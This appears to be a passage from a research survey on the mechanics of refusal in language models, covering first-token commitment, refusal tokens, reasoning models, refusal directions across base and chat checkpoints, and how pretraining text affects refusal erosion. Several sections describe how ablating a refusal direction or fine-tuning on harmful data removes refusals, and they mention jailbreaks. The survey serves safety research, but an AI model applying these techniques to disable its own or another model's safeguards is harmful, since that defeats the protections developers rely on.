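Qi and colleagues' base models usually finished refusals that the researchers had started. But in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) found a model that often did not finish them. They fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a programming model, on harmful examples, then grouped 110 harmful requests by how likely the model was to open its response with a refusal.

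| Probability of a refusal opening | Requests | Refusals that turned into harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

More than two-thirds of the responses became harmful even when a refusal opening was almost certain, so a high probability of "I cannot" is not a reliable measure of refusal.

This does not contradict the earlier result, because the model had just been trained on harmful responses. That training may have weakened the link that pretraining text normally creates between the opening of a refusal and the rest of it. The finding comes from one model, and Tian and colleagues do not report the same breakdown for that model before the harmful training.

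One defense protects the opening of a refusal and its continuation separately. During fine-tuning, one loss term keeps the probabilities for the first response token close to those of the original model, and another trains the model on complete refusals. Using both terms worked better than using either alone in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

Developers can also train a model to indicate with its first token whether it will refuse. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, put one special token before every refusal in the SFT data and another before every ordinary response. After training, the model first predicts one of the two tokens and then writes a response to match. The team trained the base version of Llama 3 8B this way, using general chat data and about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot.

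Jain and colleagues could change the refusal rate without retraining the model by setting a threshold on the probability of the refusal token. With a threshold of 0.3, the model produces the token whenever its probability is above 0.3, and raising the threshold to 0.8 makes refusals rarer. Lowering the threshold made the model refuse more of the requests it should decline, but it also increased over-refusal. When the training data included harmless requests that resembled ones the model should decline, models trained with the tokens offered a better trade-off than a model trained without them. Using a separate token for each of five categories also let the researchers adjust one kind of refusal at a time.

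These models show that one early token can control most of what follows. They had learned to put the decision in a single token, though, so they are not evidence that ordinary models work this way. Even in these models, the refusal token does not guarantee a refusal. Jain and colleagues used a judge to check what the model actually wrote. In early tests with DPO, they found that the model needed SFT first to learn the desired refusal behavior.

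### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes hundreds or thousands of tokens before its answer, so it could in principle consider the request before deciding whether to refuse. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether this happens in four open models, including the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think.

A simple classifier trained on the model's activations at the first token of its reasoning predicted the final decision with a score of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The text of that token was almost useless for prediction. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the prompt's end, before the model had written anything.

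A predictable decision is not necessarily a fixed one, so the researchers also cut the reasoning short at various points and sampled several answers from each. If a share $q$ of the answers from one starting point are refusals, the remaining uncertainty is

$$V = 4q(1-q)$$

which is 1 when refusal is as likely as compliance and 0 when every answer agrees. With 95 percent refusals, it is 0.19. The average was below 0.2 after only a fifth of the reasoning, and it fell further as the reasoning continued.

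The reasoning often made the answer seem less settled than it was. In 15 to 34 percent of samples, the text switched between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance. Depending on the model, 71 to 92 percent of these switches had no significant effect on the answer. Most of the others moved the answer in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation occurs, but rarely.

Turning reasoning on left the models' usual decision to comply or refuse unchanged for 70 to 97 percent of prompts. No model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. OLMo 3 Think and two others became more compliant, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more. The models gained little from reasoning even on tests that the researchers chose for their difficulty, though deciding early is not a fault on the many requests that need little thought.

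The visible opening matters less in reasoning models. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, studied Llama and Qwen models trained on reasoning from DeepSeek R1. Nearly all the models' responses began with words like "Okay" or "Alright", including those that ended in refusal. But the first position still influenced the outcome. Making the reasoning begin with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety", reduced the rate of harmful responses from 49.2 to 20.1 percent in the Qwen model and from 37.4 to 4.5 percent in the Llama model.

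Yang and colleagues also found that an internal refusal signal dropped at the first generated token. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found that in poorly aligned reasoning models, the signal stayed high during the reasoning and fell in the last few tokens before the answer. In better-aligned models, it fell little or not at all.

Both studies included models distilled from R1, so different models alone do not explain the disagreement. The studies also used different measures. Yang and colleagues used directions from related chat models, while Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on the final token of finished examples and applied it to other positions. Both are indirect measures of the decision. The resampling test is more direct, and in that test most commitments came early in the reasoning. *ShallowDefend* shows that training can move the decision later,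 but reasoning alone does not seem to.

### Whether early commitment is specific to safety training

The influence of the first few tokens may not be specific to refusal. A story that begins with a cat usually goes on being about a cat, and a response that begins as a refusal usually remains one. In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) give a general theory of this effect and prove that features of an output can become fixed within a few steps, called a critical window, both in language models and in the diffusion models that generate images.

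The basic test for finding a critical window is to remove the end of an output and let the model write it again. Suppose the output is a story about a cat. If the cut comes after the cat first appears, the new ending will probably mention a cat too, but if it comes before, the new story may be about a dog. The critical window is at the point where the results change.

Preference data show a similar pattern outside safety. Qi, Qiu and colleagues report in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the signal distinguishing preferred from rejected responses is often concentrated in the early tokens. The study of Llama 2 and Gemma also cites earlier work in which the difference between base and chat models faded over the course of ordinary responses.

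The objection is right about the mechanism, but a critical window does not have to come at the start. In Li and colleagues' experiments on math and reasoning problems, the windows often coincided with mistakes in the middle of a solution. Refusals have an early window largely because developers train models on responses whose first words show whether the model will refuse. Further training can also make that early commitment less binding. After recovery training on 256 harmful requests, the same model was much more likely to refuse after it had started to comply. Li and colleagues' theory supports this kind of training.

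Fine-tuning on harmless data provides a partial control. When Llama 2's chat version was fine-tuned on database queries or conversation summaries, the gradients were again largest at the first few tokens. The model was likely to open with a friendly phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the training examples went straight to the answer. After ten steps, its harmful response rate had risen from 1.5 percent to 13.6 percent with the queries and 22.1 percent with the summaries. After more than 600 steps, the rates were only slightly higher, at 14.9 and 25.5 percent.

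Stock openings may explain much of why fine-tuning changes a model most at the first few output tokens, for helpful answers as well as refusals. They also shape the refusal direction inside the model. This could be tested directly by training one model on refusals with a fixed opening and another on equally long refusals with varied openings, then comparing how far each differs from the base model at every token. Training a third model on harmless responses with a fixed opening would show how much of the effect is unrelated to safety.

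## The refusal direction followed from base model to finished model

If post-training mainly teaches a model how to open its responses, the refusal direction may also change then. Arditi and colleagues thought the direction was largely inherited from the base model, because chat models' refusal directions already separated harmful from harmless instructions in the base models. Three later studies computed a separate direction at each stage of training. In most of the models they tested, the base model's direction had little in common with the finished model's.

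Researchers also transfer a refusal direction from one model to another and check whether adding or removing it there changes refusals, because cosine similarity measures only how closely two directions align, not what they do.

### Base directions in finished Llama, Gemma and Qwen models

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues computed refusal directions for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and two chat models built on it, Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and Meta's Instruct model. They did the same for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. They computed each direction from 128 harmful instructions in the public AdvBench dataset and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. They then tested it on 100 prompts of each kind and counted the responses that opened with a stock refusal phrase.

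The table shows the effect of changing each chat model along its own refusal direction or its base model's. The unchanged chat models refused at most 3 percent of the harmless prompts.

| Chat model | Harmful prompts refused, no change | Harmful, own direction removed | Harmful, base direction removed | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3 SFT | 99% | 79% | 99% | 100% | 85% |
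| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the base model's refusal direction had almost no effect. In the base model itself, adding the direction raised refusal of harmless prompts from 1 to 59 percent, but removing it lowered refusal of harmful prompts only from 21 to 17 percent. LLaMA 1 behaved similarly in the 2024 experiments on base models.

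The 85 percent result for the Tülu 3 SFT model is odd. The base direction caused more refusals of harmless prompts in this model than in its base model, but removing the direction had no effect on refusals of harmful prompts. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is more inclined to refuse in general, and that DPO may have reduced this tendency in Meta's model.

Their comparison cannot test the suggestion about DPO, because Meta's model is not a later version of the Tülu 3 checkpoint but a different developer's model trained on different data. Tülu 3's own DPO checkpoint is public and would be a better match. The team also added each direction at its full length, so some of the effect may come from the length of the added vector. Adding random directions of the same length would show how much.

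The Tülu 3 direction did work in Meta's model. Removing it cut refusals of harmful prompts from 98 to 36 percent, and adding it raised refusals of harmless ones from 0 to 98 percent. Two developers who started from the same base model had therefore produced related refusal directions, neither of which resembled the base model's. Both may have trained on refusals with similar openings, or their training may have built on some part of the base model that its own refusal direction doesn't capture.

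Du and colleagues conclude that base directions do not transfer well in Gemma or Qwen either. Their figures support this for Gemma but only partly for Qwen, where removing the base direction cut refusals from 85 to 13 percent, nearly as much as removing the chat model's own direction. The Qwen result is consistent with the 2024 finding that the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 share much of their refusal mechanism.

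Some of the mismatch in Llama may come from measuring at different token positions. The team took the base direction from the fourth-to-last token of the prompt, the Tülu 3 direction from the second-to-last and the Instruct direction from the last. The base prompts also had plain speaker labels instead of a chat template. But in Gemma and Qwen, the team used the last token and the same layer for both versions, so a difference in position cannot explain why Gemma's base direction failed.

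Post-training doesn't change every direction this much. The same researchers computed a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and it was very similar in base and chat models. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the base model's truth direction flipped answers about as effectively as the chat model's own. The comparison slightly favors the truth direction, because the truth experiments gave every model the same text, without a chat template.

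### A weak match in OLMo 3

Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal directions of the base and Instruct versions of OLMo 3 7B, using 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts. Both directions came from the same layer and from the template token where the prompt ends and the assistant's reply begins. Their cosine similarity was 0.155.

To see how small this is, give both directions a length of 1 and split the finished one into a part along the base direction and a part perpendicular to it:

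$$\hat r_{\text{final}} = 0.155\,\hat r_{\text{base}} + 0.988\,u$$

Here $u$ is a direction perpendicular to the base direction, also of length 1. Squaring the two coefficients gives 0.024 and 0.976, so only about 2.4 percent of the finished direction's squared length lies along the base direction. The angle between the two directions is about 81 degrees.

The overlap is still larger than chance would produce. Two unrelated directions in a space with this many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.012, but activations vary far more along some directions than others, which makes accidental overlap more likely. When Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions with the same uneven variation, 95 percent of the cosines were below 0.070. The measured value is about twice that, so the base model had a weak precursor of the finished direction.

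Reblitz-Richardson split the prompts in half and computed each direction separately from each half. The two estimates agreed almost perfectly (reliability 0.99), so noise does not explain the low value.

The precursor also did not move closer to the finished refusal direction late in pretraining. Across 13 checkpoints from the third and last phase, its cosine similarity with its own form at the end of pretraining rose from 0.93 to 1, while its cosine similarity with the finished refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

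These checkpoints come after the midtraining phase, in which OLMo 3 was trained on examples from the Tülu 3 SFT data. Training on the assistant refusals in that data evidently did not produce the finished direction. However, the midtraining text used blank lines instead of chat markers, so it would have done little to teach the base model to prepare a refusal at the template token where the study measured the direction. The comparison is also purely geometric and does not test whether the base direction changes refusals in the finished model.

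Reblitz-Richardson contrasts this with how OLMo 3 represents moral content. For each of three datasets of stories and everyday judgments, the study subtracted the average activations on neutral text from those on morally loaded text. The three resulting directions span the paper's "moral subspace". The cosine similarity between this subspace and the one at the end of pretraining rose from 0.869 at step 1,000 to 0.999. SFT then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, which lowered the similarity to 0.757, and DPO and RL left it there.

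The paper compares 0.999 for moral content with 0.155 for refusal, but the first figure compares stages within pretraining, while the second compares the model before and after post-training. Across post-training, the figure for moral content is 0.757. That is still far above 0.155, so the paper's conclusion holds. Post-training kept most of the moral representation and largely replaced the refusal direction.

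OLMo 3's activations also vary very little along the finished model's refusal direction, which ranks in the lowest tenth of comparable random directions for variance. The base model's direction ranks at about the 37th percentile. Post-training seems to have put the refusal signal in a part of the activations that the model otherwise hardly uses, which would help explain why removing it does little other damage. Ablating the direction in the finished model lowered the refusal rate from 25 percent to zero on the study's prompts, while accuracy on moral judgments barely changed.

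### A working direction appears during SFT in OLMo 2

Labunets could not show that any direction controlled refusal in the base checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B. By the end of SFT, the model had a direction that controlled some of its refusals and was already closely aligned with the finished model's refusal direction.

Ablation had a much larger effect after DPO than after SFT, even though the direction had hardly moved. DPO and the stages after it therefore seem to have made refusals depend more on a direction that SFT had created. Ablation had a similarly weak effect on the Tülu 3 SFT model in the table above, which still refused 79 percent of harmful prompts after its own direction was removed. Both SFT checkpoints come from Ai2, so the weak effect may be due to Ai2's recipe and not to SFT in general.

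### Why similar openings produce similar updates

Labunets also suggests why SFT would create a single direction. The explanation starts with the first token of a refusal, which has an outsized influence on the rest of the response.

Let $h$ be the activation in the last layer just before the response begins, and let $w_k$ be the vector that the model uses to score token $k$. Leaving out a constant for each token, the score is $w_k \cdot h$. If the training example opens with token $a$, the loss on that token is

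$$\ell = -\log p_a = -w_a \cdot h + \log \sum_k e^{w_k \cdot h}$$

Differentiating with respect to $h$ gives

$$\nabla_h \ell = -w_a + \sum_k p_k w_k$$

Training lowers the loss by moving against this gradient. It pushes the activation toward the vector of the refusal's first word and away from the average vector of the words the model currently predicts. If every refusal opens with "I", the $w_a$ term is the same for every harmful prompt. As long as the model's predictions for those prompts are also similar, training pushes their activations in nearly the same direction.

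In an invented example, a model can start its reply with only three words, "I", "Sure" and "Unfortunately", whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. It gives these words probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, in that order, after one harmful prompt and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 after another. If both refusals open with "I", the pushes are (0.9, -0.8, -0.1) and (0.8, -0.7, -0.1), and their cosine similarity is almost exactly 1. If the second refusal opens with "Unfortunately" instead, its push becomes (-0.2, -0.7, 0.9) and the similarity falls to 0.21, which is above zero because both pushes point away from "Sure".

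Training changes weights, not activations, so the push reaches the activations indirectly. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$, the change is about

$$\Delta h \approx -\eta\, J J^\top \nabla_h \ell$$

where $J$ records how much each weight affects the activation. To see whether the result still resembles the refusal direction, Labunets took the finished OLMo 2 model, made one tiny training step on each of 60 examples separately, and measured how the activations moved.

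Training steps on refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction on average, while steps on harmful answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. In a middle layer where ablation works well, the main axis of these movements had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, so it captures about 31 percent of that direction's squared length. The first-token loss therefore accounts for a substantial part of the refusal direction but not most of it.

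This test used a model that already refused, and training such a model to start its replies with any other word, even a random one, would push it away from refusing. The result shows that further training moves the model along its existing refusal direction, which is weaker evidence than watching the direction form in a base model.

### How varied openings change the direction

To measure how concentrated a set of updates is, Labunets uses the stable rank. Stack the updates as the rows of a matrix $M$ with singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure the strength of the matrix along each of its main directions. The stable rank is

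$$\operatorname{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\max_i \sigma_i^2}$$

It is 1 if all the rows lie along one line, and it grows as they spread over more directions.

A short lemma connects this to the training data. Let $E$ have one row for each of $N$ refusals and one column for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 marking the token that opens the refusal. No refusal has two first tokens, so $E^\top E$ is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, which contains the number of refusals $n_k$ that open with each token $k$. These counts are the squared singular values of $E$, and they add up to $N$. Therefore

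$$\operatorname{sr}(E) = \frac{N}{\max_k n_k}$$

which is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common opening. If 80 refusals all open with the same token, the stable rank is 1. If they are spread evenly over 16 openings, each appears five times and the stable rank is 80/5, or 16. But if half of the 80 open with "I" and the rest use 15 other words, it is only 2. A few unusual refusals make little difference as long as one opening dominates.

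The lemma describes only the target words, but the actual gradients also depend on the model's predictions, which different openings don't change at first. Labunets kept 80 harmful prompts fixed and paired them with refusals from pools of 1 to 16 openings. The gradients became more varied as the pool grew, but in the last layer the increase soon leveled off. The increase was about twice as large in a middle layer, where the refusal direction has its strongest effect.

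Labunets tested whether this matters for behavior by fine-tuning separate copies of the finished OLMo 2 1B model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry prompts. Each copy learned refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, used equally often, and trained until it refused at least 60 percent of the prompts.

Copies trained with more openings had more varied refusal activations, and ablating a single direction removed fewer of their refusals. Labunets also followed two of the copies throughout training. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points in the copy trained with 8 openings and 37.5 points in the copy trained with 16.

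Because the prompts were the same in every copy, the difference must come from the refusals. The prompts were also harmless, so a model can learn a refusal response that ablation can remove without representing the topic as dangerous. But every copy started from a model that already had a refusal direction, and training may have only connected chemistry to it. The experiment also used one small model and tested only the removal of a single direction, so varied openings might offer little protection against removing several.

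The explanation covers SFT but not DPO or RL, which use different losses. For SFT, it gives a reason to expect low cosine similarity between the base and finished models' directions. If the finished model's direction depends partly on how the training refusals begin, it need not match the direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts in the base model.

### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

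A direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts could reflect whether the model recognizes a prompt as harmful or whether it is about to refuse. In most chat models these go together, because the model refuses most of the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two using harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

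The team compared the model's activations at two places in the prompt. At the last word of the user's request, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the prompt, after the template's closing markers, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model accepted. At the end of the request, the activations therefore reflected harmfulness, and a few tokens later they reflected the model's decision to refuse or comply.

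According to Zhao and colleagues, the harmfulness direction, computed at the end of the request, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction in Llama 2. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To tell their effects apart, the team followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

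A reader of the team's summary objected that answering "No" is not a refusal, since a model that was refusing would decline to answer. The team replied that the direction may work more shallowly, producing refusal words rather than a decision to decline. Consistent with this, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No" when the request was to make a bomb, so the direction may favor the word "No" regardless of how the model assesses the request. The test still distinguishes the two directions, since they pushed the answer in opposite ways, but it does not prove that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged.

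Fine-tuning provides better evidence. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the models' internal recognition of harm barely changed. Post-training can evidently alter the decision to refuse while leaving the recognition in place. *HARC* (2026) also treats the two as separable and proposes a fine-tuning method that ties them together so that they are harder for a jailbreak to suppress.

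Reblitz-Richardson tested what refusal in OLMo 3 depends on, using 42 pairs of closely matched requests. Reblitz-Richardson replaced part of the activations for one request with those from its partner and measured how far the model's refusal signal and moral judgment moved. Swapping 16 moral directions reproduced 66 percent of the full effect on judgment but only 24 percent of the effect on refusal. Swapping a single harm direction reproduced 33 percent of the effect on refusal. Refusal thus seems to depend on a narrow harm signal and very little on most of what the model represents about right and wrong, although with so few pairs the gap between refusal and judgment is not statistically secure.

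In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the moral directions reproduced 85 percent of the effect on refusal and 79 percent of the effect on judgment. Ablating the refusal direction also lowered the model's accuracy on moral judgments from 75 to 60 percent. Model families may therefore differ in how closely their refusals are tied to what they learned in pretraining.

### Why the transfer results differ

If base models recognize harm and post-training builds most of the refusal decision, several results that seem to conflict can all be correct. Take the separation of harmful from harmless prompts that Arditi and colleagues measured in base models. At the same layer and token, the gap between the two groups along the chat direction is

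$$\hat r_{\text{final}} \cdot \left(\mu^{\text{base}}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\text{base}}_{\text{harmless}}\right) = \lVert r_{\text{base}} \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the base and finished directions. With a cosine of 0.155, the gap is 15.5 percent of the full distance between the group averages. If activations vary little along the chat direction, that may be enough to tell the groups apart cleanly. A chat direction can therefore respond to harm in a base model even if it is almost perpendicular to the base model's own direction.

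The successful and failed transfers also mostly differed in which model the direction came from. In the 2024 experiments, adding a chat model's direction to its base model made the base model refuse. A base model can already complete a refusal, so the added direction only has to make it start one. Du and colleagues moved directions from base models to chat models. A base model's direction that mostly reflects harmful topics may not affect the signal that determines whether the chat model refuses. The 2024 team ran one such base-to-chat test, on LLaMA 1 and Vicuna, and it also failed.

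In the 2024 experiments, removing either the base or the chat direction stopped most refusals in the base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, so these models seem to have had a working refusal decision before chat training. Du and colleagues' ablation result agrees for Qwen but not for Gemma, whose chat model still refused 87 percent of harmful prompts after they removed the base direction. Gemma's post-training may have added a second way to refuse that works without the inherited one.

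Pretraining data may explain some of the difference between families. Alibaba pretrained its Qwen models partly on instruction data, which may have taught the Qwen 1.5 base model to refuse in the same way as its chat version. The base checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B hardly refused, so there was little refusal behavior from which to extract a direction. But OLMo 3 was trained on chat examples with refusals before post-training, and its base direction was still unlike its final one, so such data alone don't ensure that the two directions match.

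Prompt format is harder to rule out. Zhao and colleagues found that deleting the template tokens after a harmful request made chat models much less likely to refuse it. The refusal signal apparently forms at these tokens, which mean little to a base model that has never trained on them. Testing such a model with an unfamiliar template may miss a refusal signal that it would show in another format, but using a different format for each model means comparing activations at tokens that don't correspond.

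Directions with low cosine similarity can still have similar effects. The base direction in Llama 3.1 8B had very low similarity to the Tülu 3 direction, yet adding it made the Tülu 3 model refuse most harmless prompts. Ablation shows more clearly what a model's own refusals depend on. Ablating the base direction reduced refusals a great deal in Qwen 1.5's chat model, slightly in Gemma 2's and hardly at all in the two Llama models.

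### Features found only in chat models

A direction summarizes thousands of activations with a single average. A sparse autoencoder gives more detail by learning a large dictionary of features and describing each activation as a sum of a few of them. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models at once, which lets researchers look for features that only one of the models uses.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared a base model with its chat version and found several refusal-related features that only the chat version used. One became active after the model had refused a request, which fits the idea that post-training builds new mechanisms for refusing. Others responded to sensitive topics, to stereotypes about race and gender, or to harmful content in the user's message. Post-training may therefore add to both a model's recognition of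 harm and its refusal decision.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a sparse autoencoder trained on a Gemma base model could reconstruct most of the chat model's refusal direction. The reconstruction had a cosine of 0.86 with the original, so the base features captured about 74 percent of the direction's squared length. After the autoencoder was trained further on chat data, the cosine rose to 0.98.

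This result is compatible with the 0.155 in OLMo 3. The 0.86 shows that the base model's features can be combined into the chat direction, while the 0.155 shows that a base model does not combine its features that way when given a harmful prompt. Post-training could therefore build a new refusal signal largely from existing features. However, a large dictionary can reconstruct many directions, so the 0.86 would be easier to interpret alongside the figure for a random direction.

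### One direction or several

A model may have more than one refusal direction, though all of these comparisons assume it has only one. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for eleven kinds of prompt and found that the directions fell into two broad groups. Those for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to those for vague requests or requests beyond the model's abilities. Ablating the safety direction left many refusals in the second group, but ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds suppressed refusals broadly.

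The paper's sparse autoencoder analysis suggests that different kinds of refusal share a core of common features, and that each kind adds some of its own, many of which affect how the model words the refusal. Steering along any of the directions seems to make the model refuse because it activates enough of that core.

Part of the difference between those directions may come from the prompts' topics. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in the same form. In each set, one prompt asked about something the model could not know, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another asked for something unsafe or private. The other two were close variants that the model should answer.

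In six models from three families, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where it was highest. This is well above the 0.4 to 0.6 typical of Joad and colleagues' directions, although the studies differ in other ways.

A classifier trained to detect safety refusals recognized knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognized safety refusals with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy, where guessing would score 50. Features specific to each kind of refusal appeared mainly in later layers, so Son and colleagues propose that a model first computes the decision to refuse and then the reason for it.

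This shared commitment could help explain the "incompetent refusals" of base LLaMA 1, which often claimed to be unable to comply when steered toward refusing. A base model may have learned to decline mostly from people who did not know the answer, and safety training could then have linked harmful requests to the same commitment. This account of how the overlap arose is a guess, because Son and colleagues tested only chat models.

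The number of directions may also depend on the training data. Across seven sets of prompts, Labunets found stable ranks of only about 1 to 3 for refusal activations in OLMo 2 1B, close to the single direction that Arditi and colleagues described. Other researchers have found that refusal in other models forms a cone spanning several directions. If repeated openings concentrate refusal into a few directions, both descriptions could be right for the models they came from. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, published in October 2026, still treats as open the question of whether any of this structure exists before post-training.

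## How pretraining affects which refusals are learned and which survive

Two experiments from 2026 tested what pretraining contributes to refusal by varying it and keeping post-training the same, using models with about 1 billion parameters. In both, the finished models differed in which requests they refused or how often, which they should not have done if refusal came entirely from post-training.

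### Six copies with different final text

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) changed only the last text a base model saw. They took a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B from early in pretraining, after about 49 billion tokens, and made six copies. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, about 1 percent of what came before, from a different source: ordinary web text, web text chosen with a different filter, writing about how AI systems should behave, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety text described harmful scenarios and gave unsafe draft responses, followed by critiques or revisions.

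Every copy then went through the same post-training. SFT used 100,000 instruction examples, including some refusals. DPO used 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset in which AI models rated the responses.

The researchers wanted to know how much refusal each copy lost after SFT, which they call refusal erosion. For copy $c$ and test $b$ it is

$$E_b(c) = R_b(\theta_c^{\text{SFT}}) - R_b(\theta_c^{\text{final}})$$

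where $R_b$ is the share of the test's prompts that the model refuses. A copy that refuses 90 percent after SFT and 60 percent after DPO has an erosion of 30 points. The team counted refusals by phrase matching, which agreed with WildGuard on 97 to 99 percent of responses.

After SFT, the web-text copy refused 89.5 percent of harmful prompts and the safety-text copy 88.2 percent, averaged over three tests. The two were also close on instruction following and general ability. DPO then lowered their refusal rates by different amounts. The table includes a control that went straight from the 49-billion-token checkpoint to SFT.

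| Test | Erosion, no extra text | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The safety-text copy started with a slightly lower refusal rate than the web-text copy but ended higher, at about 64 percent compared with about 57 percent. Some of the safety text came from BeaverTails, so the researchers removed overlapping prompts from the tests.

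DPO on general preferences does not target refusal, so the loss of refusals is a side effect. Ai2's own OLMo 2 1B shows a similar loss, and the unsafe rate also rose after DPO in OLMo 3. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that the released SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B refused 75 percent of harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak, the DPO checkpoint refused 61 percent, and the finished model refused 57 percent. Across the same checkpoints, refusal of benign prompts fell from 44 to 31 and then 30 percent.

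### Which text protected refusal

The second kind of web text and the mathematics gave no protection. Text about AI behavior helped slightly on two tests and hurt on the third, even though it contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text did. So the copy trained on safety text probably did not keep its refusals just because its training text contained more refusal phrases. The researchers suspect that refusals are harder to erode when the model has trained on text that examines why a response would be harmful.

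The educational text does not fit this explanation well. After DPO, the copy trained on it had an average refusal rate statistically indistinguishable from the safety-text copy's, even though educational text has no obvious connection with harmful requests. Something other than safety content may therefore also protect refusal. However, three runs of post-training per copy could easily miss a real difference, and the educational text had little effect on AdvBench.

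DPO changed the weights of the web-text and safety-text copies by almost exactly the same amount, so the safety-text copy did not simply learn less from it. The two copies' activations along a refusal direction did not clearly differ either, so the mechanism is unknown.

The order of the training data mattered a great deal. The researchers trained two more copies of the model on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. Refusal fell by about 21 points on average in the copy trained on the safety text last. It fell by about 36 points in the copy trained on the safety text first, slightly more than in the copy trained on ordinary web text alone, so another 500 million tokens of web text were enough to cancel the protection.

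The difference also appeared with RL. The researchers trained the SFT versions of the web-text and safety-text copies on greatest-common-divisor problems, rewarding only correct answers. Both reached about 59 percent accuracy, but refusal fell 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 in the safety-text copy. With a second arithmetic task, it fell 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively. Training on math alone can therefore reduce refusal, though OLMo 3.1 Think became more likely to refuse during a long RL run on mixed data.

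### Limits of the protection

The safety-text copy also kept more of its refusals of harmless prompts. On OR-Bench, with refusals measured by WildGuard, its refusals eroded 9.8 points less than the web-text copy's on harmful prompts and 12.8 points less on harmless or borderline ones. A harm classifier showed at most a weak difference between the two copies' outputs. The safety-text copy seems to have kept a general tendency to refuse, with little improvement in telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

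Training on safety text may not always increase refusals of harmless prompts. When the team repeated the experiment on Pythia 1B, the refusal rate fell by 25.3 points in the web-text copy and 10.5 in the safety-text copy, but both refused about 38 percent of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. The Pythia copies were less evenly matched after SFT, with refusal rates of 84.3 and 79.6 percent, so this comparison is somewhat weaker than the one on OLMo.

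The protection also shrank when the same 500 million tokens came later in pretraining and made up a smaller part of it.

| Pretraining before the final text | Final text as a share of it | Erosion prevented by safety text |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | About 0.5 points |

The middle figure is uncertain because it varied between post-training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. When the team instead shortened the final text at the 49-billion-token checkpoint, 50 million tokens still had a clear effect and 5 million had almost none.

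The three repeated runs varied only post-training, so the main comparison had just one base model for each kind of final text. An unusual pretraining run is unlikely to explain a gap of 8 points, because the protection reappeared in Pythia, in the copy trained on safety text last, and in a copy trained on the safety text only once. But chance in pretraining can have a large effect on refusal when two models share less of their training history.

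### Which jailbreaks work depends on the pretraining run

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compared models built from 75 separate pretraining runs. The base models came from DataDecide, an Ai2 collection of 1-billion-parameter models trained on 25 corpora, with three random seeds for each corpus. The researchers gave each base model Tülu 3's SFT and OLMo 2's DPO twice, with the examples in a different order each time, for 150 models in all.

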